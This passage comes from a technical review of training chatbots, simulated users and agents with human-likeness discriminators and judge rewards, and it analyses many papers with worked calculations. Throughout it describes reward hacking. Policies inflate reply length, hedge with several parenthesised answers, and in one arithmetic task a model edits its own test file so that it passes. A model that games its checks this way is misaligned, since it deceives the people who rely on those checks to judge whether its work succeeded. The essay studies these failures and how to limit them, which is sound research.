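| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The reply-only judge failed as a reward, although it looks best. The chatbot learned to write replies that sounded natural but ignored the logic of the conversation. This judge gives a reply the same score wherever it appears, so irrelevance did not lower the chatbot's reward. The only judge the team considered usable was the one given the conversation, even though it missed more than two-thirds of the strange replies.

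Accuracy on a fixed test was therefore a poor guide to which judge would work. The strange replies had exploited an earlier judge, and training a policy can produce new exploits. The collection was also probably tiny, since nearly all the percentages in that column correspond to whole numbers out of 32.

A similar thing happened with the chatbot's other reward, for empathy. A reward model that outputs a single number chose the better reply in 98% of test cases, compared with 93% for the team's reasoning judge. But when the team used the single-number model in training, the chatbot's replies grew until they reached the maximum length.

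It isn't clear how much the new human-likeness judge improved the finished chatbot. The chatbot's score on a public test of human-likeness rose from 2.85 to 3.08 after supervised training, and to 3.12 after reinforcement learning, which also used the empathy reward. A panel of four language models raised its rating for natural language from 13.7 to 21.7 out of 30, but the panel included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done badly at recognising human writing.

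The chatbot also lost some ability. The team's private test measured whether it could remember the conversation, keep track of who had said what, and use common sense. The original model scored 45.5%. The score fell to 29.1% after supervised training and recovered only to 34.6% after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues blame the mix of supervised data, which contained far more role-play than companion conversation. The reward therefore probably didn't cause the loss, but the final chatbot scored higher than the original for human-likeness and lower on skills that a good conversation needs.

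### Paying for named traits

The Echo-N1 judge outputs a reason for each verdict, but nobody can list in advance what it rewards. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) built a score from traits that people can read. They started with transcripts of Turing tests, in which a person chats with a human and a machine and guesses which is which. They had GPT-5 make the same guess for 557 pairs of conversations and explain its choices, then condensed 2,735 reasons into 32 statements about conversational style.

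GPT-5 next rated how well each statement described each conversation, from 1 to 5. A logistic regression found the weights that best separated humans from machines, and the researchers kept the 16 statements with the largest weights. The human-likeness score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i W_i + b,$$

where $A_i$ is the rating for trait $i$, $W_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. These are some of the weights:

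| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 |
| Small typos and informal grammar | 0.71 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 |
| Builds on the other person's message | 0.31 |
| Impatience, ending the chat quickly | 0.26 |
| Stays on topic and steers the conversation | −0.18 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

With everything else equal, raising the rating for typos from 1 to 5 adds 2.8 points to the score, while doing the same for follow-up questions subtracts 1.7. A chatbot could therefore raise its score by making more typos and asking fewer follow-up questions. The score was 77% accurate at separating humans from machines in the Turing tests, so the weights do describe that data. Perhaps the machines there asked too many follow-up questions, or the regression had trouble separating traits that tend to occur together. Either way,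 a trait that helps identify a person doesn't necessarily make a conversation better.

The researchers used the score to rank simulated conversations in which language models played patients. They then trained seven models to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each of 7,175 pairs. They tested one of these models, Qwen2.5-14B, by having 69 people play a doctor and chat with two "patients" side by side. The participants chose the more human-like patient, and uncertain choices and ties counted for partial credit.

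| Model | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on the score | 227 | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 207 | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34.3% |

Training seems to have made the model more human-like, but the evidence is modest. Each model's win rate combines its results against both opponents. Judging from the totals, only 108 comparisons were directly between the trained model and the original, and the published figures are consistent with a tie between them. In that case, the trained model's higher win rate would come from beating GPT-4o-mini more often than the original did.

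The participants weren't asked which patient gave better answers. When they explained their choices, 22 of 55 mentioned brevity, 18 mentioned telltale signs of AI such as long dashes, and 11 mentioned imperfections such as filler words. These resemble the traits that the score rewards, so people can also judge human-likeness largely by style.

Hasan and colleagues claim that training didn't affect the models' overall performance, but they tested only emotional intelligence, not reasoning or factual knowledge. They acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't cover every ability. On one benchmark, the smaller models improved, one of them from 33.7 to 46.8, while Qwen2.5-14B fell from 54.7 to 52.3.

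The readable score did make side effects easier to find. Brevity changed most during training, as its large weight would suggest. The model's conversations also became more alike on several traits, including follow-up questions. This resembles mode collapse, and a single overall score would not have shown it.

### Fixed and retrained judges

The judges in *Echo-N1* and *HAL* stayed fixed while the policy trained, but Jiwei Li and colleagues kept retraining their discriminator, so the two designs can fail in different ways.

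A fixed judge will keep rewarding any mistake that it scores highly. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a small fixed judge learned to write very long replies, ask unnecessary questions and repeat recent turns word for word. A reward based on length led to new exploits. The same tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, but the model had never trained against that judge, so it had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

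As the phone-number example showed, a fixed judge also can't adapt when a policy overdoes a human habit, so it may score a policy that is always casual above real people. For this reason, *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) caps the reward, so that a simulated user gains nothing from seeming much more human than a real person. *HAL* limits the problem by choosing all its training conversations beforehand, so its policy can't discover new exploits by trial and error, though it can still overdo the preferred traits.

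A discriminator that keeps training can lower the score of anything the policy overdoes, including exploits such as writing long replies. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with a language model that learned to imitate another. When the discriminator was frozen, the imitator began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, with replies of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the discriminator kept training, the imitator remained stable for thousands of steps. This is good evidence that retraining prevents some exploits, but the imitator was copying a machine, and human conversation may be harder to learn to recognise.

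But retraining can make the discriminator so accurate that it gives all of the policy's replies similarly low scores, as happened with the film subtitles. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) finds that a common training objective encourages these similar scores. The objective penalises the discriminator by $\log(1 + e^{-(t-s)})$, where $t$ is the score of the example to imitate and $s$ is the score of the policy's reply. Suppose $t$ is 2 and the policy has written two replies. If both score 0, the average penalty is 0.13. If one scores 1 and the other −1, it is 0.18. The discriminator's penalty is therefore lower when it gives both replies the same score, but the policy learns from the difference between their scores.

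The reward also changes with the policy, so a rising score doesn't show steady progress. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends on which of the policy's replies the discriminator trains against. A discriminator that sees only the latest replies might stop penalising an old fault, and the policy could then return to it. The paper's method keeps some comparisons throughout training to make the reward more stable, much as Fu and colleagues kept samples from earlier rounds.

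Retraining also can't correct a fault that the discriminator can't detect. The evaluator that so often labelled replies generated by random sampling as human had been trained on replies from that same system. More rounds of the same training would have helped only if the evaluator could learn to detect when a reply didn't fit the message.

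## What if sounding human is the goal, as for simulated users?

Developers train and test conversational systems on simulated users. A simulated user should make typos, get impatient and forget requests as often as real users do, even though these would be faults in an assistant. If it does so too rarely, developers will miss the failures they are looking for. Rewarding human-likeness is therefore much closer to the designer's aim for a simulated user than for a system acting as a restaurant clerk.

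Simulation also avoids part of the problem of private wishes. In the earlier example of two towns, everyone politely accepted the same restaurant, although most people in one town had wanted somewhere livelier. A clerk would need to know the difference, but a simulator that reproduces the polite acceptance is accurate in both towns as long as the clerk asks the same questions. If a new clerk asks "Would you prefer somewhere livelier?", the two towns will answer differently, and the old recordings don't show how. Simulators are often meant to test systems that real users haven't met yet, so they will face this problem.

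### Training a simulated user against a discriminator

In *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built simulated users for Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. They wanted to expose failures such as dismissive replies, invented memories and conversations that go in circles.

Their method, DIAL, starts from a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned on up to 160,000 real sessions to write the user's next message. The model's input includes a profile of the user, summaries of earlier sessions, recent messages and a summary of the real session it is supposed to re-enact. Each round of adversarial training then goes as follows:

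1. Have the simulator talk to the chatbot.
2. Train a new discriminator on real sessions and on sessions from the latest simulator. After each user message, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the session is real.
3. Give each simulated message a reward equal to the change in the discriminator's log-odds.
4. At the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, sample eight alternatives and rank them by reward.
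5. Pair the best alternative with a worse one, and keep the pair only if the first has a positive reward and the second a negative one.
6. Train the simulator to prefer the better message in each pair.

The reward in step 3 is

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

Suppose the discriminator's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after one message and falls to 0.2 after the next. The first message gets a reward of 0.41 and the second gets −1.79, so the second is a good candidate for revision. The eight alternatives follow the same conversation, so they share the same $p_{t-1}$ and their ranking depends only on $p_t$. The subtraction still affects which messages to revise and which pairs to keep.

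Step 6 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without running reinforcement learning. With $u_c$ for the chosen message, $u_r$ for the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the simulator from the previous round, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(u_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(u_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_r)}\right]\right).$$

Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. The loss for a pair starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 once the chosen message is twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. At that point, training pushes the two apart less than half as strongly as it did at the start.

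### Did the simulator become more realistic?

Zhu and colleagues report that three rounds reduced the discriminator's accuracy from near-perfect to near-random, but their detailed figures are less impressive. Two of the discriminators were right 76.5% and 74.0% of the time overall. Their accuracy rose from 53% and 54% after the user's first message, when there was little text to judge, to 87% and 90% by message 25, so the simulators they judged could pass for human briefly but not for a long session.

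People found the simulator harder to detect after each round. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had two minutes to pick the real one. The table also shows how well the simulator reproduced the chatbot's failures. For 14 versions of the chatbot, the researchers compared the share of its messages that contained a failure in simulated sessions with the share in real ones. They also measured how far the mix of failure types in simulated sessions diverged from the real mix, with zero meaning a perfect match.

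| Simulator | Annotators identified the real session | Correlation with real failure rates | Divergence in failure types | Distinct words as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 67% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| After round 1 | 64% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| After round 2 | 56% | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| After round 3 | 55% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The last column shows that adversarial training restored much of the variety that fine-tuning had suppressed. Real users scored 0.48.

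Fine-tuning alone brought the overall failure rate close to the rate with real users. Failures appeared in 3.02% of the chatbot's messages to real users and in 3.07% to 3.31% of its messages to the fine-tuned simulators, including those trained adversarially. With general-purpose language models that were only prompted to play a user, the rate was between 0.98% and 2.54%. Those models were too agreeable. GPT-4o, for instance, almost never became aggressive towards the chatbot, so the chatbot had fewer chances to fail. The adversarial rounds mainly made the simulator better at showing which chatbots fail more and how they fail.

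That improvement is promising but uncertain. With only 14 chatbots, the correlation of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.94, and the correlation of 0.53 has an interval of about 0 to 0.83. Each simulator also comes from a single training run. The annotators made 100 judgements per simulator, so the drop from 67% to 55% is less than two standard errors.

GPT-5 identified the chatbot's failures, but only roughly. On 100 real sessions, a human annotator agreed with only 45% of the failures GPT-5 flagged, though GPT-5 missed only 14% of those the annotator found. Some of these errors should cancel when real and simulated sessions are compared, because GPT-5 labelled both. However, what counts as a failure here still depends partly on GPT-5's judgment.

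A test on a real product change provides even less support for the adversarial stage. The researchers had trained three chatbots on synthetic data from the simulator to make them fail less, but in simulation all three failed more often. With real users, one failed significantly more often, one slightly more often, and one slightly less often (1.42% instead of 1.54%), though the last two changes could be chance. Zhu and colleagues describe the directions as consistent for all three, but the third chatbot failed more often in simulation and less often with real users. The test also used the simulator from before adversarial training, so it can't show what the adversarial rounds added.

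### Do preference pairs prevent exploitation?

Zhu and colleagues chose DPO because they expected reinforcement learning to exploit a fixed discriminator. They argue that comparisons between specific messages are more robust than absolute scores, and that working in rounds "naturally prevents reward hacking". The pairs do limit the harm a flawed discriminator can do, because within a round the simulator trains on a fixed set of them and can't keep generating new messages to find ones that score well.

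But preference pairs are not a safeguard in themselves, because the discriminator also picks the winner of each pair. If it scores long messages too highly, the longest of the eight alternatives will tend to win, and DPO will train the simulator to write long messages. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and two similar methods consistently over-optimise in models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, meaning that further training on the preferences eventually makes the results worse.

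Retraining the discriminator each round probably matters more. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of training a reward model and then a policy, using a separate "gold-standard" model to represent the true preferences. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after about three, and some over-optimisation remained.

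Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, directly tested retraining the discriminator. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play people who use AI assistants, with real conversations as the human examples. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined human-likeness and how well the simulated user conveyed its assigned task. When the discriminator was fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to earn the maximum reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns.

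They then compared several rewards for human-likeness. One came from a discriminator retrained every 25 steps, half on recent conversations and half on older ones. Two others came from a language-model judge, which either rated a conversation from 1 to 5 or chose between it and a real one. After training, they ran each conversation through three detectors: one trained on that particular simulator, one trained on many simulators, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. A conversation passed if at least one detector scored it as more likely human than not.

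| Reward for human-likeness | Conversations that passed | Average score from the simulator's own detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Judge's rating | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Judge's choice between real and simulated | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| None, only the other rewards | 42.0% | 6.6% |
| Retrained discriminator | 71.8% | 9.4% |
| Supervised training only | 68.2% | 25.3% |

Training the simulator with rewards from the fixed discriminator or either judge made it easier to detect than training it with no reward for human-likeness. Retraining the discriminator prevented this without any preference pairs. The result supports DIAL's practice of replacing the discriminator every round, but not the claim that preference pairs protect against this problem. Zhu and colleagues could have separated the effect of the pairs from that of replacing the discriminator by keeping the first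 discriminator for all three rounds, but they report no such test.

Even with a retrained discriminator, reinforcement learning made the simulator more human-like only by Pangram's score. The detector trained on that simulator gave its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being human, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning, and gave real conversations about 96%. The detector trained on many simulators also rated its conversations less human than before. Part of the decline probably comes from the pressure to convey the task, since the simulator without a human-likeness reward scored even lower. Still, the simulator had learned to evade one series of discriminators while remaining easy for a new one to recognise.

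DIAL shows no sign of exploitation this blatant. The simulator wasn't trained on human detection or failure types, so its improvements on those measures are better evidence than the discriminator's accuracy. But Zhu and colleagues state that they assume the discriminator rewards realism rather than "exploitable artifacts".

### Rewarding what people really said

A simulator can also learn from human conversations without a judge, by raising the probability it assigns to the replies people gave. Kanishk Gandhi, Agam Bhatia and Noah Goodman compared the two approaches in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on DailyDialog, a collection of written conversations about everyday life. Splitting its 11,118 training dialogues at every turn gave 76,052 examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the next human reply.

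An untrained copy of the same model served as the judge. It compared the generated reply with the real one and awarded up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including the same information. Unlike DIAL's discriminator, it wasn't trained on the simulator's replies and didn't score whether a reply sounded human. The researchers had also considered rewards for style and intention, but even the ratings from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, correlated weakly with people's (0.35 and 0.34).

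The alternative was to maximise the log-probability of the real reply. Without reasoning, this is ordinary supervised training. With reasoning, the model first writes a thought $z$ about the conversation $x$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(y|x,z)\right],$$

where $y$ is the real reply. The gradient has two parts. One makes the real reply more probable after the thought. The other makes a thought more probable if it helped to predict the real reply better than the other thoughts sampled for the same conversation.

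The researchers measured the average log-probability of real replies that the model hadn't seen in training. Two annotators also compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate.

| Training | Log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
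| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Supervised | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If these are averages per token, supervised training raised the typical probability of each token in a real reply from 2.8% to 18%, while training on the judge's reward lowered it to 1.2%. The judge's scores still rose, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. One trick was to put several possible replies in parentheses, presumably because one might match the real reply.

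The −10.2 may exaggerate the harm, because a thought can commit the model to one reply and make all others very improbable. Suppose the real reply has a probability of 0.5 after half of the thoughts and 0.0001 after the rest. The average log-probability is −4.95, but the model would give that reply about a quarter of the time, and the log of that probability is −1.39. But the human comparisons don't have this problem, and neither judge-trained model won any of them.

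The results are strong evidence against this judge but not against judges in general, because this one was small and its questions rewarded replies for covering the content of the real reply rather than for talking like a person. The advantage of reasoning over supervised training is also unproven, since a 2.5-point difference on 100 replies could easily be due to chance.

### Can a better judge do as well?

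*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* used a far larger judge, with 397 billion parameters, and asked it which of two replies a particular user had written, a question better suited to this goal. The judge received examples of the user's earlier messages, and the training also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one. In tests on chats with AI assistants and on Reddit discussions, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the resulting replies as more human-like than those from simulators trained with a similarity reward or a log-probability reward.

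This may not contradict the DailyDialog result, because the log-probability method was incomplete. The researchers left out the term that directly trains the model to give the real reply, because training was more stable without it. The remaining reward favoured only thoughts that made the real reply more probable. They also didn't include this version in their test with people, so the comparison with log-probability relies on a language model's judgement.

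The human test compared the other methods. In each case, 360 participants helped to judge which of two replies the real user had written.

| Training | Simulated reply chosen, chat | Simulated reply chosen, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Judge of human-likeness | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, the judge's reward clearly improved on supervised training. On chat, people found the replies of the simulator trained with this reward more convincing than real ones 57% of the time. The researchers count this as the best result, but a simulator that behaved exactly like real users would be chosen 50% of the time. The simulator may have learned to write unusually typical human messages. The supervised simulator was closer to 50%, though that alone doesn't prove it matched real users better.

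A simulator can convince a classifier that it is human without matching how people behave, and this is easiest to see in uncommon behaviour. Suppose that after a certain suggestion, 70% of real users agree, 20% ask what it means and 10% get annoyed. If a fixed classifier rates agreement as slightly more human than the other replies, the simulator gets the most reward by always agreeing. Every reply is believable, but a developer who tests a chatbot on this simulator won't learn how the chatbot handles annoyed users.

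Log-probability penalises overusing one reply. A simulator that matches the three percentages averages −0.80, the highest possible, while one that agrees 98% of the time and gives each of the other replies 1% of the time averages −1.40. A discriminator that keeps training can also discourage overuse by scoring the neglected replies above the overused one, as in the phone-number example.

Supervised training has the right objective, but it shares the usual weakness of behavioural cloning: the simulator never trains on its own sessions. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, increasing the training data from 40,000 to 160,000 sessions reduced the share of distinct words from 0.43 to 0.38, further from the real users' 0.48. The first adversarial round raised it to 0.47, perhaps because a discriminator that reads the whole session can detect repeated phrases.

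## Does adding a separate measure of task success solve the problem?

A simulated user only has to resemble real users, but a booking system also has to make the right booking. An obvious remedy is to reward task success directly and supplement that reward with the discriminator, as Li and colleagues did with their frozen discriminator. Others have combined a success signal with a discriminator that keeps training alongside the policy.

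### A second critic for booking cinema tickets

Peng and colleagues trained an agent to book cinema tickets. They generated user goals from 280 labelled human conversations and gave them to an agenda-based simulator. A dialogue succeeded if the agent booked a ticket that met the user's constraints.

Their starting point was advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains the policy alongside a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state. Peng and colleagues added a discriminator that scores single state-action pairs, with a critic of its own. After each dialogue, the method updates the actor with the task reward and then again with the discriminator's reward. (The printed formulas would reward the agent for looking unlike the experts, which is presumably a slip in the notation.)

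The expert examples in this experiment were 50 successful dialogues from a software agent the researchers had trained earlier, so they show what success looks like, not how humans book tickets.

| Agent | Success | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 41.34% | 16.00 |
| A2C, task reward only | 81.24% | 15.43 |
| BBQN-Map, which explores actions of uncertain value | 81.56% | 18.75 |
| A2C with the discriminator | 87.52% | 13.52 |

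The agent with the discriminator learned faster and more steadily than the others and finished 6.3 points above plain A2C. The paper reports 5,000 test dialogues and the researchers' poster reports 2,000, but with either number the standard error of the gap is only about one point.

The discriminator therefore changed the final policy as well as the speed of training. But the agent with the discriminator also earned a higher average task reward (5.93 against 5.08), which is what plain A2C was trained to maximise, so plain A2C must have stopped short of the best policy available to it. More training might have closed the gap, or the plain A2C agent might have been stuck.

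The paper also describes no baseline that learns from the 50 successful dialogues, so some of the gain may come from those examples rather than from the adversarial reward. Imitating the dialogues directly might have worked just as well.

### Choosing the weight

Alternating between two rewards avoids having to choose a weight explicitly, but the sizes of the rewards still determine which one prevails when they conflict. The trade-off is easier to see if we add them. Suppose a dialogue has five turns and earns

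$$R = \text{success} + w \sum_{t=1}^{5} \log D_t,$$

where success is 1 or 0 and $w$ is the weight on human-likeness. Plan A reads every detail back to the user before booking, which clerks seldom do. It succeeds 90% of the time, and the discriminator gives each turn 0.4. Plan B books straight away, as clerks do. It succeeds 60% of the time and scores 0.5 per turn.

The five logarithms add up to −4.58 for plan A and −3.47 for plan B. Plan A therefore has the higher expected reward only if $0.9 - 4.58w > 0.6 - 3.47w$, or $w$ is below about 0.27.

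| Weight $w$ | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.27 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | −1.39 | −1.13 |

At a weight of 0.5, the policy learns to give up 30 points of success to sound slightly more like a clerk. The limit on the weight also depends on the length of the task. It falls to 0.13 with ten turns instead of five, so a weight that is safe for booking a restaurant may be too high for planning a trip.

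The limit can also change during training. As the policy uses plan A more, the discriminator gets better at recognising it. If plan A's score fell to 0.2 per turn while plan B's stayed at 0.5, the limit would drop to 0.07.

Li and colleagues' reward was well within these limits, since its 120-point gap between success and failure corresponds to a $w$ of about 0.008. A weight this small makes human-likeness little more than a tie-breaker between plans that succeed about equally often. The right weight depends on how much users care about how the conversation is conducted compared with its result, which a corpus of human dialogues doesn't show.

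### Multiplying instead of adding

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals instead. None of their three tasks is dialogue: a language model fixes bugs in Python programs, writes stories, or solves arithmetic puzzles. Its reward for an output $y$ is

$$R(y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \times D(y).$$

An output that fails gets zero reward, however human it looks. The expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the outputs that pass. If we give each dialogue plan a single score equal to its per-turn score, plan A gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and plan B gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so plan A gets the higher reward without anyone having to choose a weight.

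Damani and colleagues say this makes correctness the primary objective. That's true when comparing a failed output with a successful one, but not when comparing policies. If plan B's score rose to 0.6, it would also earn 0.36, despite failing four times as often. Under the product, a policy can still make up for more failures by being more human-like, and nobody has chosen how much human-likeness should offset a failure.

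The form of the discriminator's reward matters more here than it did before. With the log-odds, a correct output with a score of 0.286 would receive −0.92 and an incorrect one would receive 0, so the model would get more reward for failing the task. Using $D$ itself as the reward avoids this because $D$ is always positive.

Multiplying the rewards also makes it harder to learn from long dialogues. An untrained policy rarely completes a task with three domains, so nearly all of its dialogues would receive zero reward, and the discriminator couldn't guide it towards its first success. Adding the rewards keeps that guidance, which Peng and colleagues used a discriminator to provide.

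### What each reward achieved alone

The three tasks differ in where the demonstrations came from and in how reliable the check was.

| Task | Demonstrations | Check | Success before and after training with both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Fixes written by people | Unit tests | 50% to 65% |
| Writing stories | Popular stories from Reddit | A language model prefers the story to a human one | 2% to 22% |
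| Arithmetic puzzles | Solutions by the language model o4-mini | A test file that the model can edit | 20% to 60% |

For each task, the researchers compared the combination with supervised training on the demonstrations, the check alone, and the discriminator alone.

In bug fixing, the check alone raised accuracy about as much as the combination did. But the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to, whereas people usually change only a few characters or lines. The discriminator alone kept the changes small but didn't improve accuracy, and supervised training had much the same result. With both rewards, the model fixed more bugs than with the discriminator alone and made edits about the same size as human ones.

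All the human examples were fixes, yet the discriminator's reward alone did not raise accuracy, so the discriminator had not learned to recognise working code. Damani and colleagues point out that a small edit is directly visible in a demonstration, whereas correctness is only implicit. Booking dialogues have the same problem, because the dialogue acts can be identical whether or not the hotel is suitable.

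The story task has no objective check, so a judge model chose between the model's story and a human one. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite during training and GPT-5.5 in the final test. Training on the judge's choice alone gave a slightly higher win rate than combining it with the discriminator, but it made the stories less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods. The combination stayed closer to the human mix of styles. Training on the discriminator alone also stayed close to that mix, but it hardly improved the win rate.

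The discriminator also caused problems when it was given whole stories, because it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories varied widely during training. To fix this, the researchers had a language model summarise each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and gave the discriminator only the summary. This worked better, but it meant that the researchers chose which aspects of human writing the model should match.

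### When the check can be cheated

Each arithmetic puzzle gives three or four numbers and a target. For example, the numbers 2, 29 and 54 can make the target 56, since 54/2 + 29 = 56. The model returns its solution along with the file that tests it, so it can pass by changing the test. A tenth of the demonstrations included this cheating.

With the check alone, the model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test file instead. Damani and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising the model for moving away from its supervised starting point, but the cheating rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength they tested. With the discriminator, the cheating rate was 1%, and accuracy almost matched that of a model trained on a test it couldn't edit.

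Cheating rose briefly around step 30 before falling back. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the model. The formula for the optimal discriminator supports this. If half of the model's passing outputs cheat, a cheating output scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

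The same formula doesn't explain why cheating stayed so low. If only 1% of passing outputs cheat, a cheating output scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91 and an honest one scores 0.48, so the reward should push cheating back up towards the 10% in the demonstrations. Perhaps the model cheated too rarely by then for training to reinforce it. The discriminator also trained partly on older outputs, including some from the burst of cheating, which would have lowered its score for cheating. Damani and colleagues don't claim that their method will always prevent exploitation.

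Adding the rewards instead of multiplying them made little difference in bug fixing but allowed cheating in the puzzles. With the scores above, a cheating output would earn 1 + 0.17 = 1.17 under addition, well above the 0.64 for an honest attempt that fails. Under multiplication, the cheating output would earn 0.17, compared with 0.64 for an honest success.

This is the best evidence that a discriminator can repair a faulty success measure. The repair worked because cheating was easy to detect and most of the demonstrations were free of it.

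### A discriminator as the only reward

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* uses generative adversarial distillation, which has no separate reward for task success. A small student language model answers 200,000 prompts from real chats, and a discriminator learns to score a teacher's answers above the student's. The teacher is GPT-5-Chat, so the method rewards resemblance to another machine rather than to people.

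GPT-4o rated each student answer and a reference answer out of 10. The score is the student's percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means the ratings were equal. The largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after supervised training on the teacher's answers, and 52.1 after adversarial training. If the reference got 8 out of 10, the last two scores would correspond to ratings of about 8.2 and 8.7. Human annotators also preferred the adversarially trained student in more than half of the comparisons in almost every pairing.

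So a discriminator alone can improve answers when the examples are better than the student's own. It probably helps that much of what makes a chat answer good is visible in the text, whereas a program has to be run to be sure it works.

The researchers still used a measure of quality to select the student, though not as a reward. They saved the student every 50 steps and chose the version with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length. The chosen 14-billion-parameter student wrote 439 tokens per answer on the main test, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the supervised student. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, so the extra length may account for some of the gain.

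Later work suggests that the discriminator helps modestly but may not be necessary. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* repeated the method with two students and three other judges, and found average gains of 0.1 to 2.4 points over supervised training. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the discriminator. They paired each teacher answer with the answer the student had given before any training, and used DPO to make the student prefer the teacher's. This matched or beat the adversarial method in 15 of 16 comparisons and took about a tenth of the time. However, the average lead was only 0.9 points, and the adversarial scores came from the original paper rather than a new run.

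### Where does the success measure come from?

Adding a measure of task success to a learned reward brings back the problem that learned rewards were meant to avoid, which is determining whether a dialogue succeeded. Peng and colleagues could check whether a ticket met the user's constraints only because their simulator had a list of them. Real users could supply some of the missing information through occasional feedback, like the feedback Liu and Lane used to update their discriminator, but not all users will give it.

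Even with a written list of requirements, it may be unclear whether a task succeeded. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that a response can meet some requirements and miss others, which makes a pass-or-fail score too coarse. Multiplying that score by $D$ doesn't help, because a partly completed task still gets zero reward.

The combined reward also inherits the check's mistakes. The English restaurant dialogue, for example, satisfied the user but failed the objective check. Multiplying the two scores gives that dialogue no reward, even if every turn is what a good clerk would have done. Adding them still denies it the whole success bonus. Damani and colleagues leave unreliable checks of this kind to future work.

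The discriminator has a better chance of correcting the opposite mistake, where the check passes a bad dialogue. For instance, task success ignores whether a system recites details from the database more than the clerks did, but the discriminator would penalise it. But it can't help when the bad dialogue looks normal. If a user politely accepts a restaurant without mentioning that they wanted somewhere quieter, both rewards are high.
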